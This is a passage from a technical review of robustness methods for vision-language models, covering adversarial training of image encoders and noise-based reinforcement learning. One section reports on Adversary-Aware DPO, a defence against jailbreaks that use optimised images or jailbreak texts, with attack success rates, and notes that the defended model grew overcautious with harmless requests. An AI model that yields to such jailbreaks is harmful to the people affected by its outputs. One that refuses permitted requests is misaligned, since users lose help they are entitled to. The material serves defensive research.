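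The search is approximate, so a model can look more robust than it is if the tester doesn't search hard enough. In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) measured a captioning score of 61.1 for one model under a single type of attack and 35.1 under a stronger sequence of attacks with the same perturbation limit.

Within these limits, the original label is nearly always correct. Black digits on a white price tag still read 37 after every pixel value has changed by 4 levels. Very faint digits are an exception, because digits and background less than 8 levels apart can become the same shade.

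### Holding the text or the features fixed

Most of this work has focused on CLIP, a pair of encoders that place images and texts in a shared space, where a photo of a dog lies close to the words "a photo of a dog". LLaVA and several other VLMs use CLIP's image encoder, so a robust version of it could protect all of them.

TeCoA, from 2022, was the first method for making CLIP robust without giving up its ability to recognise classes it hadn't trained on. *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), a review of these defences, explains that standard adversarial training breaks the match between images and texts. TeCoA therefore keeps the text embeddings $\psi(t_k)$ of the 1,000 ImageNet class names fixed and trains the image encoder $\phi$ to place each perturbed image $z$ near the right one:

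$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TeCoA}} = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(\phi(z),\,\psi(t_y))}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(\phi(z),\,\psi(t_k))}}.$$

Schlarmann and colleagues point out that the loss ignores every text that isn't an ImageNet class, so training can distort the features of other objects. They also note that the loss depends only on the direction of the feature vector, while VLMs use its length as well.

Their own method, FARE, needs neither labels nor texts. It holds the original encoder $\phi_{\mathrm{org}}$ fixed and trains a copy to reproduce the original's clean features from perturbed images:

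$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FARE}} = \max_{\|z - I\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \|\phi(z) - \phi_{\mathrm{org}}(I)\|_2^2.$$

The clean image lies within the perturbation limit, so a low loss also means that clean features have barely moved. An engineer can then swap the new encoder into LLaVA without retraining anything else. The loss is the same squared distance that lowered scores when Li, Xiao and colleagues used it on heavily degraded images. Averaging over several possible clean images is less of a concern here, because a change of 4/255 seldom leaves doubt about what the original looked like.

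Schlarmann and colleagues trained both methods on ImageNet and tested them on 13 other classification datasets. With a perturbation limit of 2/255 in training, average accuracy on clean images was 73.1% for the original CLIP, 67.0% for FARE and 60.0% for TeCoA. Accuracy on car models fell from 77.9% with the original CLIP to 70.5% with FARE and 50.1% with TeCoA. On satellite images it fell from 62.6% to around 26% with both methods, perhaps because ImageNet contains few similar images. Under attacks limited to 2/255, the original CLIP scored zero and both methods scored about 43%. At 4/255, double the limit used in training, TeCoA scored 27.0% and FARE 20.5%.

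Later methods mostly vary what the new encoder must match. According to *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026), PMG-AFT matches the original model's predictions instead of its features. AdvFLYP matches both while training on web images with their captions. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) replaces class names with detailed captions because label-based methods tend to overfit to the training set. GLADIATOR, one of the baselines in *AGFT* (2026), spreads the features over more dimensions and adds noise to them.

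### Robust from the start

FARE trains for only two passes through ImageNet, using about 0.2% of the computation that went into CLIP. Malik and colleagues argue that so little training limits how robust the encoder can become. They instead take encoders that other researchers had trained adversarially on billion-scale web data, keep them frozen, and train LLaVA's projector and language model to work with them.

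The table gives results for captions (COCO, scored by agreement with human captions) and for questions about text in photos (TextVQA, percentage correct). Both defences trained with a budget of 4/255, the same as the attacks.

| Encoder in LLaVA-1.5-7B | COCO, clean | COCO, attacked | TextVQA, clean | TextVQA, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 126.5 | 3.6 | 44.1 | 0.0 |
| FARE | 117.3 | 35.1 | 33.4 | 9.7 |
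| Robust-LLaVA, largest encoder | 110.4 | 76.6 | 24.3 | 14.5 |

Under attack, Robust-LLaVA's caption score is more than double FARE's. Malik and colleagues describe its clean performance as comparable to that of other defences, but on TextVQA it scores 20 points below CLIP's 44, a drop about twice as large as FARE's. The comparison also changes several things at once, because Robust-LLaVA's encoder has a billion parameters, compared with 304 million for CLIP's, and its language model had the chance to adapt.

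The trade-off remains when a model uses both encoders side by side. Adding CLIP brought the model's clean scores almost back to CLIP's level, but its caption score under a somewhat weaker attack fell from 93.2 to 18.1, because an attacker needs to fool only the less robust encoder.

### AdPO: preferring the undisturbed answer

*AdPO* (Liu, Gui and colleagues, ICLR 2026) treats adversarial training as a preference problem. Like FARE, it searches for the perturbation of each ImageNet photo that moves the encoder's features furthest from their original values. The VLM's description of the clean photo becomes the preferred response $y_w$, and its description of the perturbed photo $I_{\mathrm{adv}}$ becomes the rejected response $y_l$. The VLM writes new descriptions as training proceeds, so the method needs no labels.

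A DPO-style loss compares the two, each with its own image:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PIO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid I, q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid I, q)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid I_{\mathrm{adv}}, q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid I_{\mathrm{adv}}, q)}\right).$$

Suppose the model describes the clean photo of a price tag as "a tag reading 37" and the perturbed photo as "a parking ticket". Training makes the first description more likely given the clean photo and the second less likely given the perturbed one. DPO's derivation doesn't cover this loss because the two descriptions are conditioned on different images.

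Because the two responses are conditioned on different images, the model still updates when the responses are identical. If the attack fails and the model writes "a tag reading 37" both times, the loss raises the probability of that description on the clean photo and lowers it on the perturbed one, which pushes the model to be sensitive to a change it had correctly ignored. Liu and colleagues write that the model doesn't update when the two responses are indistinguishable, but that is true of ordinary DPO, where identical responses to the same image cancel, and not of this method.

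A second loss works against this by rewarding the clean description on the perturbed photo:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{AIO}} = -\sum_t \mathrm{sg}(p_t)\,\log p_t, \qquad p_t = \pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid I_{\mathrm{adv}}, q, y_{w,<t}).$$

The symbol sg means that training treats the weight $p_t$ as a constant. A token that the model still gives a probability of 0.5 gets half the gradient it would get from an ordinary supervised loss, and a token at 0.01 gets a hundredth. Training therefore concentrates on tokens whose probability the attack has lowered but not brought close to zero. The total loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PIO}} + \lambda\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{AIO}}$, with $\lambda = 1$.

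Training uses the language model but changes only the image encoder's weights. Liu, Gui and colleagues (2025), in the first version of *AdPO*, explain that this preserves the language model's abilities and lets other VLMs use the encoder. To reduce the computation needed, they train the encoder inside a small VLM whose language model has 450 million parameters, then move it into LLaVA-1.5-7B. Training all the weights gave slightly worse results after the transfer.

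In the next table, every defence trained with a budget of 2/255 and faced attacks of 4/255. VQAv2 contains general questions about photos.

| Encoder in LLaVA-1.5-7B | COCO, clean | COCO, attacked | TextVQA, clean | TextVQA, attacked | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 37.1 | 0.0 | 74.5 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 98.4 | 30.3 | 24.1 | 8.8 | 66.9 | 21.8 |
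| FARE | 109.9 | 31.0 | 31.9 | 9.1 | 71.7 | 23.0 |
| AdPO | 115.3 | 47.6 | 35.5 | 17.6 | 73.6 | 37.6 |

AdPO almost eliminates the loss of accuracy on clean images. Under attack, it beats FARE by 15 points on VQAv2, where the standard error with 500 questions is about 2 points. But an attack still halves its accuracy on both question sets.

The scores under attack for CLIP, TeCoA and FARE exactly match those Schlarmann and colleagues had published. Those earlier attacks ended with a more precise, more compute-intensive stage, plus targeted attacks on the question sets. Liu and colleagues say they follow the same approach, but the attack they describe doesn't include these stages. If they left them out, some of AdPO's lead comes from facing a weaker attack than the other models did.

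The results on other models are more reassuring, because the AdPO team had to train and attack FARE themselves. On TextVQA with clean images, Qwen2.5-VL scored 79.2% with AdPO and 65.1% with FARE, compared with 79.3% for the original model. Under attack, it scored 37.2% with AdPO and 20.8% with FARE.

The weighting in the second loss also matters. In an ablation whose scores match those for VQAv2 at 2/255, replacing the weighted loss with an ordinary supervised one lowered accuracy under attack from 52.3% to 41.1%, and clean accuracy from 73.6% to 70.0%. The first version of the paper used the ordinary loss. Adversarial training still lowered clean accuracy in the small VLM used for training, from 69.5% to 65.2% on VQAv2.

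AdPO fails most often when the attacker's target answer is close to the truth. In one example, the answer changed from people walking down a busy street to people playing on it, and in another from a white frisbee to a white plate. Changing "37" to "31" might well be a similar case, and that change would matter more to a shopper than a caption about a parking ticket.

### Adversary-Aware DPO: keeping a refusal

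The preferred response can also be a refusal. Weng, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Adversary-Aware DPO*, train VLMs to refuse harmful requests even when an attacker has optimised the accompanying image. Their inner search looks for the perturbation $\delta^*$ that makes a harmful response $y_r$ most likely, and the outer update favours a safe response $y_p$ on that same perturbed image:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_p \mid I + \delta^*, q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{AT}}(y_p \mid I, q)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid I + \delta^*, q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{AT}}(y_r \mid I, q)}\right).$$

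Both responses belong to the same pair of images, so the normalising constant cancels, unlike in AdPO. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{AT}}$ was itself adversarially trained, with one supervised loss that raises the probability of safe answers on perturbed images and another that preserves ordinary answers. Weng and colleagues used only 200 harmful image–text pairs and 500 ordinary examples, and applied LoRA throughout the model, not just to the image encoder.

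The tests separate the effect of the robust reference model from that of the perturbed images in the DPO loss. The first column below gives the success rate of attacks that optimise a new image for each of 200 harmful requests. The second gives the success rate of jailbreak texts (prompts written to get around the model's refusals) paired with unoptimised images. The last two give scores for general helpfulness.

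| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Optimised images (%) | Jailbreak texts (%) | MM-Vet | LLaVABench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.0 | 42.0 | 29.9 | 59.5 |
| Ordinary DPO | 33.0 | 9.6 | 28.9 | 54.4 |
| Robust reference only | 1.0 | 2.4 | 23.3 | 47.7 |
| Perturbed images in DPO only | 8.5 | 9.1 | 28.9 | 51.6 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.2 | 24.2 | 48.2 |

The robust reference accounts for nearly all the protection against optimised images, since the difference between 1.0% and 0.5% is a single request. It also accounts for most of the loss in helpfulness. The full method scores about a fifth lower than the original model on both helpfulness tests, though Weng and colleagues call the trade-off slight. They suggest that the model has become too cautious with harmless requests. Some developers might prefer to use perturbed images only in the DPO loss, which keeps the MM-Vet score at the level of ordinary DPO and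 still blocks more than nine in ten of the optimised images.

### What robustness costs on clean images

Much of the loss in clean performance depends on the size of the perturbation budget. Schlarmann and colleagues tested LLaVA on four captioning and question-answering datasets. On clean images, it averaged 76.2 with the original encoder, 71.1 with FARE trained at a budget of 2/255, and 65.0 with FARE trained at 4/255. Under attack at 4/255, the averages were 1.0, 20.1 and 26.3, respectively. Doubling the training budget therefore lowered the clean average by 6.1 points and raised the average under attack by 6.2, so the larger budget is a poor choice unless attacks are common.

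Adversarial training hurts reading more than captioning. With the larger perturbation limit, FARE kept 89% of LLaVA's original COCO score but only 74% of its TextVQA score, probably because small letters consist of fine edges. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) describes how training on fine-grained perturbations makes a classifier rely less on high frequencies, the parts of an image that change sharply from one pixel to the next. This lowers accuracy on clean images because those frequencies also carry useful information.

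Adversarial training can also increase hallucinations. On POPE, LLaVA's F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses, fell from 84.5 to 80.8 with FARE at 2/255 and to 72.2 with TeCoA at 4/255. With AdPO, it was 83.7.

### Does it help with blur, low light and compression?

The adversarial training objective doesn't guarantee protection against blur, because blur can change pixels by far more than the limit allows. Blurring the edge of a black digit on a white tag can change a pixel's value from 0 to 128, which is 32 times a limit of 4. Any protection against blur has to be a side effect of what the model learns from smaller changes.

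Studies of image classifiers found that adversarial training gives some protection against other degradations. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) reports that it helped against every kind of noise tested and many kinds of blur but reduced accuracy on images with fog or low contrast. On the most severe contrast reduction, accuracy fell from 85.66% to 55.29%. According to the paper, noise mostly changes high frequencies, which adversarial training teaches a network to discount, while fog and contrast change low frequencies, which correspond to broad areas of light and dark.

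The best direct evidence for VLMs comes from Malik and colleagues, who had models caption COCO images under 15 corruptions. The table shows the percentage drop in each model's score from the mildest level of corruption to the most severe.

| Corruption | Original CLIP | FARE | Robust-LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 10.7 | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 33.9 | 55.7 | 27.9 |
| Defocus blur | 26.6 | 61.4 | 45.9 |
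| Motion blur | 21.6 | 61.4 | 39.6 |
| Fog | 14.5 | 84.3 | 56.7 |
| Contrast | 31.2 | 94.0 | 95.7 |

FARE's score fell less than CLIP's on only two of the 15 corruptions, JPEG compression and elastic distortion. Robust-LLaVA's fell less than CLIP's on those two and three others, glass blur and two kinds of noise. The paper's claim that Robust-LLaVA is more resilient to common corruptions is true compared with FARE but mostly false compared with CLIP, an ordinary encoder. Even the gains on JPEG compression may be smaller than they look. The percentages leave out any loss already present at the mildest level, and Malik and colleagues report that CLIP performed best on every corruption, presumably in absolute score.

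The results for compression and contrast fit the 2019 explanation, but those for blur and FARE's result on noise don't. The contrast result may have a simpler explanation. If a photo keeps 5% of its contrast, two shades that were 100 levels apart end up 5 levels apart, and a model trained to ignore changes of 4 levels has learned to disregard differences of about that size.

There is hardly any evidence on low light specifically. The closest is a test by Chen and colleagues on photographed documents, which include dark and shadowed pages as well as blurred ones. Given the correct page, their answering model scored 64.5% after FARE-style training, 2 points more than after plain fine-tuning but well below RobustVisRAG's score. The FARE version was also trained on synthetically degraded documents, so even the 2-point gain may not come from resistance to tiny perturbations.

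## Degraded images in reinforcement learning

Augmentation and adversarial training both train the model to answer correctly from an altered image. Reinforcement learning can use damaged images less directly. The model can write responses from a damaged image, and the trainer can then update it as though it had written them from the clean one. *NoisyRollout* (Liu et al., NeurIPS 2025) does this with noisy images.

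### NoisyRollout step by step

The method changes how GRPO collects its rollouts and leaves the rest of the algorithm alone. For each image $I$ and question $q$, training proceeds as follows:

1. The trainer adds Gaussian noise to the image to make a degraded view, $T_s(I)$.
2. The model writes six responses from the clean view and six from the noisy one.
3. A checker compares all 12 answers with the same label and gives each a reward of 1 or 0. The trainer then computes advantages over the whole group, so responses from one view compete with responses from the other.
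4. The trainer updates the model on all 12 responses, using only the clean image.
5. The noise gets weaker as training goes on.

For response $o_i$, the update depends on the ratio

$$\rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid I, q)}{\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}(o_i \mid I, q)},$$

where $\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}$ is the model that wrote the responses. Both probabilities use the clean image, even for the six responses that came from the noisy one.

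Suppose the model reads a price tag correctly in all six clean rollouts. On their own, these would all have an advantage of zero. If the group also includes six noisy rollouts, two of them correct, then eight of the 12 rollouts are correct, the mean reward is 0.667 and the standard deviation is 0.471. Each correct rollout has an advantage of $(1 - 0.667)/0.471 = 0.71$, and each wrong one has −1.41.

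On the sharp photo, the update raises the probability of "37" and lowers the probability of the four misreadings. This helps if the noise brings out mistakes that the model also makes on other clean images, such as confusing a 1 with a 7, but helps less if the model makes them only in heavy noise.

Scoring responses to the noisy image against the clean image also distorts the update. If the model answers "31" half the time on the noisy image but only 1% of the time on the clean one, an unbiased estimate for the clean image would give each "31" from the noisy image a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. NoisyRollout gives it full weight, so the mistake counts 50 times as much as it should. GRPO's clipping doesn't correct this, because the ratio $\rho_i$ compares the new model with the old one on the same clean image and starts at 1.

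### Between augmentation and a comparison of views

NoisyRollout resembles augmentation because it adds damaged copies of the image and keeps the original label. It also uses the difference between the two views, since a gap in their success rates changes the advantages. Jerge, Pelczar and Downes (2026), in *Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels*, separate the two effects. If the clean half has mean reward $\bar r_c$, the noisy half has mean reward $\bar r_n$, and the whole group has standard deviation $\sigma_r$, the advantage of a clean rollout is

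$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r_c}{\sigma_r} + \frac{\bar r_c - \bar r_n}{2\sigma_r}.$$

The first term compares the response with others from the same view. The second is a bonus for belonging to the more successful half, and noisy rollouts receive an equal penalty. In the price tag example, the clean half always succeeds and the noisy half succeeds a third of the time. The first term is zero for the clean rollouts, so their whole advantage of 0.71 comes from the second.

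Liu and colleagues also tried versions closer to each of the two uses. When they updated the model on noisy responses paired with the noisy image and clean responses paired with the clean image, the results were not meaningfully better than ordinary GRPO's. They suspect that this version amounts to plain augmentation. When they subtracted 0.1 from the reward of every noisy rollout to sharpen the contrast, training quickly diverged. The model had learned to tell noisy rollouts from clean ones rather than to reason better.

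The paper describes the contrast between clean and noisy views as one of the method's two main benefits, but its results suggest that this contrast contributes less than half of the gain. With 12 rollouts per question, the average over six benchmarks was 56.3 with no noisy rollouts, 58.5 with six and 57.8 with all 12. Using only noisy rollouts removes the contrast, yet it kept 1.5 points of the 2.2-point gain. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the exact split is uncertain.

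Noise may help mainly by making the questions harder and the responses more varied, so that fewer groups have identical rewards. Extra clean rollouts don't have this effect. On the five benchmarks other than the geometry test set, GRPO averaged 57.5 with 16 rollouts and 57.3 with 20, while NoisyRollout averaged 58.3 with only eight. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, improved GRPO by at most half a point.

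NoisyRollout's loss doesn't specify what the model should output for a noisy image, so it doesn't directly require that output to be the same as the output for the clean image, different from it or less confident.

### How much noise, and for how long

The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 2,100 problems from Geometry3K, a set of geometry questions with diagrams. The amount of noise greatly affected accuracy. The table shows accuracy on Geometry3K's test questions and average accuracy on the other five benchmarks for each noise step used at the start of training, where a higher step means more noise.

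| Starting noise step | Geometry3K | Other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary GRPO) | 51.4 | 57.2 |
| 100 | 52.7 | 57.4 |
| 300 | 53.4 | 57.7 |
| 400 | 54.6 | 58.1 |
| 500 | 54.9 | 59.2 |
| 550 | 39.6 | 57.7 |
| 600 | diverged | diverged |

The best noise setting is close to the level at which training stops helping. At a setting of 550, accuracy on Geometry3K falls to 39.6%, about the same as before training (39.4%). Liu and colleagues explain that under heavy noise, almost none of the model's responses to the noisy images are correct, so the update mostly lowers the probability of responses that the model would not have written from the clean image.

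That explanation doesn't account for the right-hand column. At 550, the model still beats ordinary GRPO by half a point on the other benchmarks, although it has apparently lost everything it learned about its training problems.

The noise schedule, which Liu and colleagues call noise annealing, sets the strength at training step $t$ to

$$\alpha_t = \alpha_0\left(1 - \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\lambda(t - \gamma)/t_{\max}}}\right).$$

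Here $\alpha_0$ is the starting noise strength, $\gamma$ is the step at which half of it remains, and $\lambda$ controls how sharply the strength falls. The Geometry3K runs used $\alpha_0 = 500$, $\gamma = 40$ and $\lambda = 30$, and training lasted $t_{\max} = 60$ steps. The noise strength is still 497 at step 30, then drops from 462 at step 35 to 38 at step 45, and is almost zero by step 50. The model therefore trains with nearly constant noise for the first half of the run and on nearly clean images for the last quarter.

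Without annealing, accuracy on Geometry3K dropped sharply at around step 45 and ended at 43.9%, compared with 54.9% when annealing was used. The average on the other benchmarks fell only from 59.2 to 58.0. The timing of the Geometry3K drop fits the mismatch described above. As the model gets better at reading clean images, its responses to clean and noisy images differ more, but the trainer still updates it as if all the responses had come from the clean image. Two smoother schedules avoided the collapse but gained only about a third as much as the default schedule across the six benchmarks.

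Training also diverged with cropping, with rotation, and with a random choice among cropping, rotation and noise. Liu and colleagues blame lost information, which makes sense for cropping but is less convincing for rotation, since rotation keeps nearly all of a diagram. Zou and colleagues also found rotation more useful than noise in ConsistRoll. Perhaps the mismatch between the image used to generate the response and the image used in the update is again responsible. For example, a response written from a rotated triangle may refer to "the angle at the top", but the update scores that sentence against an upright triangle with a different angle at the top.

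### Better reasoning on clean images

Liu and colleagues say the method leads to "more robust visual reasoning", but they didn't test it on degraded images. Four of the five outside benchmarks contain mathematics problems with ordinary diagrams. The fifth, HallusionBench, tests for hallucinations and visual illusions, and its images aren't noisy or blurred either. The experiments show that noise during training can improve answers on clean images, but not whether the trained model reads a noisy price tag any better. Because the vision encoder stayed frozen, any such improvement would have to come from how the language model uses the same visual features.

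The improvement on clean images is modest but fairly consistent. Across four random orderings of the training data, NoisyRollout beat GRPO by 1.2 to 2.0 points on the outside benchmarks, and the main reported result is the best of the four. With a 32-billion-parameter model, the gain was about 0.8 points. The gain also persisted with the variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, where the outside average rose from 57.0 to 58.9.

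Some of the gain probably comes from tuning. On 2,100 problems from MMK12, a set of school mathematics questions, the best noise step was 450, which gained 1.5 points over GRPO. Steps of 300, 400 and 500 gained 0.4 to 0.8. Someone applying the method to a new dataset wouldn't know the best step in advance, and would have to find it without using a step high enough to make training collapse.

### NoisyGRPO and the noise level as a prior

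A correct answer about a noisy image could show that the model reasons well with little evidence, or it could be a lucky guess. *NoisyRollout* gives such an answer the same reward as a correct answer about a clean image, while *NoisyGRPO* (Qiu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) gives it less credit as the noise increases.

Their method draws a separate noise level $n_i$ for each rollout, evenly distributed between 0 (the clean image) and 1 (almost pure noise). It treats $1 - n_i$ as a prior estimate of the response's quality, before anyone checks the answer. Let $u_i$ be the reward after normalisation within the group, and $v_i$ the prior after the same normalisation. The combined estimate is

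$$\hat r_i = (1 - w)\,u_i + w\,v_i, \qquad w = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \dfrac{\gamma}{\gamma + \mathrm{std}(r)^2}},$$

with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.01$. Normalising $\hat r_i$ once more gives the advantage. As in NoisyRollout, the update uses only the clean image.

The prior gets more weight when rewards within a group vary more. Qiu and colleagues reason that a large spread suggests the noise is affecting the answers, so the noise level should say more about their quality. But rewards can vary for other reasons, and the formula can then favour a wrong answer. Consider four rollouts on the price tag, the number of rollouts that NoisyGRPO uses:

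| Noise level | Answer | Advantage in GRPO | Advantage in NoisyGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 31 (wrong) | −1.00 | 0.77 |
| 0.3 | 37 (right) | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 0.6 | 37 (right) | 1.00 | −0.03 |
| 0.9 | 29 (wrong) | −1.00 | −1.62 |

With two right answers and two wrong ones, $w$ is 0.72. The wrong answer from the clearest image therefore gets a large positive advantage, and a right answer from a noisier image gets a slightly negative one. If all four answers earn the same reward, every $u_i$ is zero and the noise level alone determines the advantages. Training then reinforces the responses from the clearer images even when no answer in the group is correct.

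The method nevertheless improved results on clean benchmarks. The table shows scores on MMStar, which covers perception, reasoning, science and mathematics, and on MME-RealWorld-Lite, a set of questions about real-world images.

| Model | MMStar | MME-RealWorld-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, before training | 55.4 | 42.1 |
| with GRPO | 54.5 | 40.8 |
| with NoisyGRPO | 58.2 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before training | 63.2 | 43.6 |
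| with GRPO | 62.6 | 42.3 |
| with NoisyGRPO | 65.8 | 44.6 |

Qiu and colleagues chose their settings by MMStar scores, so the gains of 1.0 and 1.9 points over the original models on MME-RealWorld-Lite are more reliable evidence of improvement than the MMStar results. The smaller model also scored 44.0 on MME-RealWorld-Lite after plain supervised fine-tuning on the same data.

In NoisyGRPO, noise alone lowered MMStar scores below those of ordinary GRPO. This is consistent with NoisyRollout's collapse at high noise, since NoisyGRPO samples noise levels up to pure noise and never anneals them. The noise prior partly counteracts this by giving low advantages to responses to very noisy images. That effect may explain the prior's usefulness better than its accuracy as a measure of quality does.

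The prior also fails when noise doesn't affect the answer. On MMStar's questions about coarse perception, such as the general content of a scene, both NoisyGRPO models scored slightly below the originals. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the noise level can bias the advantages in such cases, because a model can recognise a beach through a lot of noise.

### Adding noise to hidden states

The study by Jerge and colleagues, published in August 2026, tests whether the noise needs to be in the image at all. Their method, NC-GRPO, keeps NoisyRollout's two halves and its annealing schedule, but adds the noise to the language model's hidden states, the vectors it computes while processing the image and question. For a hidden state $h$ with $d$ dimensions,

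$$\tilde h = h + \sigma\,\frac{\|h\|}{\sqrt d}\,\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal N(0, I_d).$$

At $\sigma = 0.2$, the added vector is about a fifth as long as the original.

NC-GRPO affects less of the model's reasoning than the paper's title suggests. It adds the noise after the last layer, where the only remaining computation is the choice of the response's first word. Everything the model later attends to, including its processed version of the image, stays clean. The noise therefore randomly varies how a response starts, whereas pixel noise affects every word that depends on the image. Jerge and colleagues describe this limit clearly and note that they didn't compare the method with simply choosing the first word at a higher temperature.

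They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on Geometry3K and reran NoisyRollout for comparison.

| Method | Geometry3K | HallusionBench | MathVista | MathVerse | MathVision | WeMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 52.9 | 70.2 | 70.7 | 43.0 | 27.1 | 49.1 |
| NoisyRollout | 52.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 | 46.5 | 27.8 | 64.3 |
| NC-GRPO, σ = 0.2 | 53.9 | 71.3 | 70.1 | 44.9 | 28.4 | 50.5 |
| NC-GRPO, σ = 0.5 | 53.7 | 71.0 | 71.2 | 45.3 | 27.6 | 52.1 |

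NoisyRollout, which uses pixel noise, scores higher on the five outside benchmarks, averaging 56.2 against 53.5 for the better NC-GRPO setting. Most of that lead comes from WeMath, where NoisyRollout gained 15 points over GRPO, compared with 2 in the original experiments. Jerge and colleagues used a strict rule-based scorer instead of a language model to check answers, so some of the difference may reflect how a model writes its answer. Without WeMath, NoisyRollout gained 1.4 points over GRPO and NC-GRPO gained 0.9 to 1.0.

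Jerge and colleagues' rerun didn't reproduce NoisyRollout's gain on Geometry3K itself. They attribute this to the stricter scorer and a matched budget of 60 steps, but the original also ran for 60 steps. Each step of the rerun used 128 problems, while the original collected rollouts for 512 per step, so the rerun apparently involved much less training.

The GRPO baseline may have had half as many rollouts as NC-GRPO. The paper lists six rollouts per pass and 12 for methods that make two passes, which suggests that GRPO, with one pass, had six. In the original NoisyRollout experiments, going from eight rollouts to 16 raised GRPO's outside average by 0.7 points. NC-GRPO's advantage at $\sigma = 0.2$ was 1.0 point with one random seed and 0.7 with another, so extra rollouts could account for much of it.

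One experiment tested which property of the noise matters. When the researchers gave rollouts noise in matched pairs, $+\varepsilon$ and $-\varepsilon$, the outside average fell to 50.1, below ordinary GRPO. They conclude that each rollout needs independent noise. This conclusion is tentative because WeMath again accounts for about nine-tenths of the fall, and they warn against interpreting small differences on that benchmark.

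Jerge and colleagues didn't test on degraded images either. Their results, like those of NoisyRollout and NoisyGRPO, concern noise as a way to get more varied responses during training.

### ROMA and the risk of reward poisoning

ROMA, a method from May 2026, directly targets accuracy on degraded images. The ROMA paper objects to sampling responses from those images because this causes what it calls reward poisoning. When the degradation has removed the evidence needed to answer, the reward no longer measures how well the model used the image. For example, a model can get full reward for a lucky guess of "37" and none for honestly answering "I can't read it."

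When responses to clean and degraded images are pooled in one group, the rewards for the degraded images also change the advantages of the clean responses. If three of six clean responses are correct and advantages are computed from those six alone, the correct ones have an advantage of 1 and the wrong ones −1. If the trainer adds six responses to an unreadable photo, all of them wrong, the clean responses' advantages become 1.73 and −0.58. The update then rewards the correct clean responses more and punishes the wrong ones less, even though the responses are the same.

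ROMA avoids this by computing advantages only from responses the model writes to the clean image, so failures on a damaged image cannot change them. In the earlier price tag example, where all six clean answers are right, NoisyRollout obtains an advantage of 0.71 from the noisy failures, while ROMA would leave that advantage at zero.

The damaged images enter through a separate penalty. ROMA takes a response that the model wrote from the clean image and uses teacher forcing to score the same words with each degraded view in place of the clean one. The model doesn't write anything new from the degraded views, so there are no answers to reward. Let $d_k(y)$ be the KL divergence between the model's predictions on the clean image and on degraded view $k$ along response $y$. In outline, the penalty is

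$$c(y)\,\max_k\, d_k(y),$$

where $c(y)$ is 1 if the response reached the correct answer and 0 otherwise.

Because of the correctness mask $c(y)$, ROMA doesn't copy a wrong clean answer onto the degraded views, as plain consistency training would.

Taking the maximum makes the penalty depend only on the worst view. If three degraded views have divergences of 0.05, 0.23 and 0.02, the maximum is 0.23, whereas the two easy views lower the average to 0.10. Adversarial training also targets the worst case, but it searches over pixel changes instead of choosing from a short list of ordinary corruptions.

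The view with the largest divergence may well be the one in which the evidence is gone, and the correctness mask doesn't remove this risk. If the model correctly reads the sharp tag as 37 and the worst view is a grey smudge, the penalty trains it to predict 37 from the smudge. Avoiding this depends on keeping the corruptions mild enough that the question can still be answered from the degraded image. *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, by contrast, rewards responses for depending on the image.

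Teacher forcing also limits what the model can learn from the penalty. Once a response contains the words "the tag reads 37", the model can work out the rest of the calculation from the text, so its later predictions will be similar whatever the image looks like. The useful part of the penalty comes from the few words where the model reads the image. In actual use, a model that sees a blurred tag is not given the correct reading, and if it writes "the tag reads 31", the penalty has not trained it to recover.

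A model trained with ordinary GRPO loses 9.7 points on the corruptions that ROMA trains on, and ROMA regains 2.4 of them. On corruptions that ROMA does not train on, GRPO loses 14.9 points and ROMA regains 2.3. The gains are almost equal, so ROMA's benefit extends beyond its training corruptions. But ROMA recovers only about a quarter of the loss on the corruptions it trains on and about 15% on the others. Some of the remaining loss may be unrecoverable because the corruption has erased the evidence.

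### MIRA: misleading text instead of a damaged image

*MIRA* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to recover after a misreading by leaving the image clean and putting an error into the text. This error is less adjustable than blur, but the correct response is clearer because the image still contains all the evidence. If the text has 31 and the photo clearly shows 37, the model should answer 37.

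To create an example, the model first describes the parts of the image that matter for the question. GPT-5.4 then changes a detail so that the description points to a wrong answer. A text-only checker must answer correctly from the original description and incorrectly from the altered one, which filters out changes that don't affect the answer. During training, the model's response begins with the altered description, as though the model had written it.

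In half the rollouts of each group, the trainer inserts a sentence such as "Wait, I may have misinterpreted the image." The model continues from there, and GRPO compares responses with and without the reminder. The trainer excludes the inserted text from the loss, so the update doesn't make that text more or less likely.

The reward is

$$R = 0.4\,r_{\mathrm{format}} + r_{\mathrm{acc}} + 0.2\,r_{\mathrm{cor}}\,r_{\mathrm{format}}\,r_{\mathrm{acc}},$$

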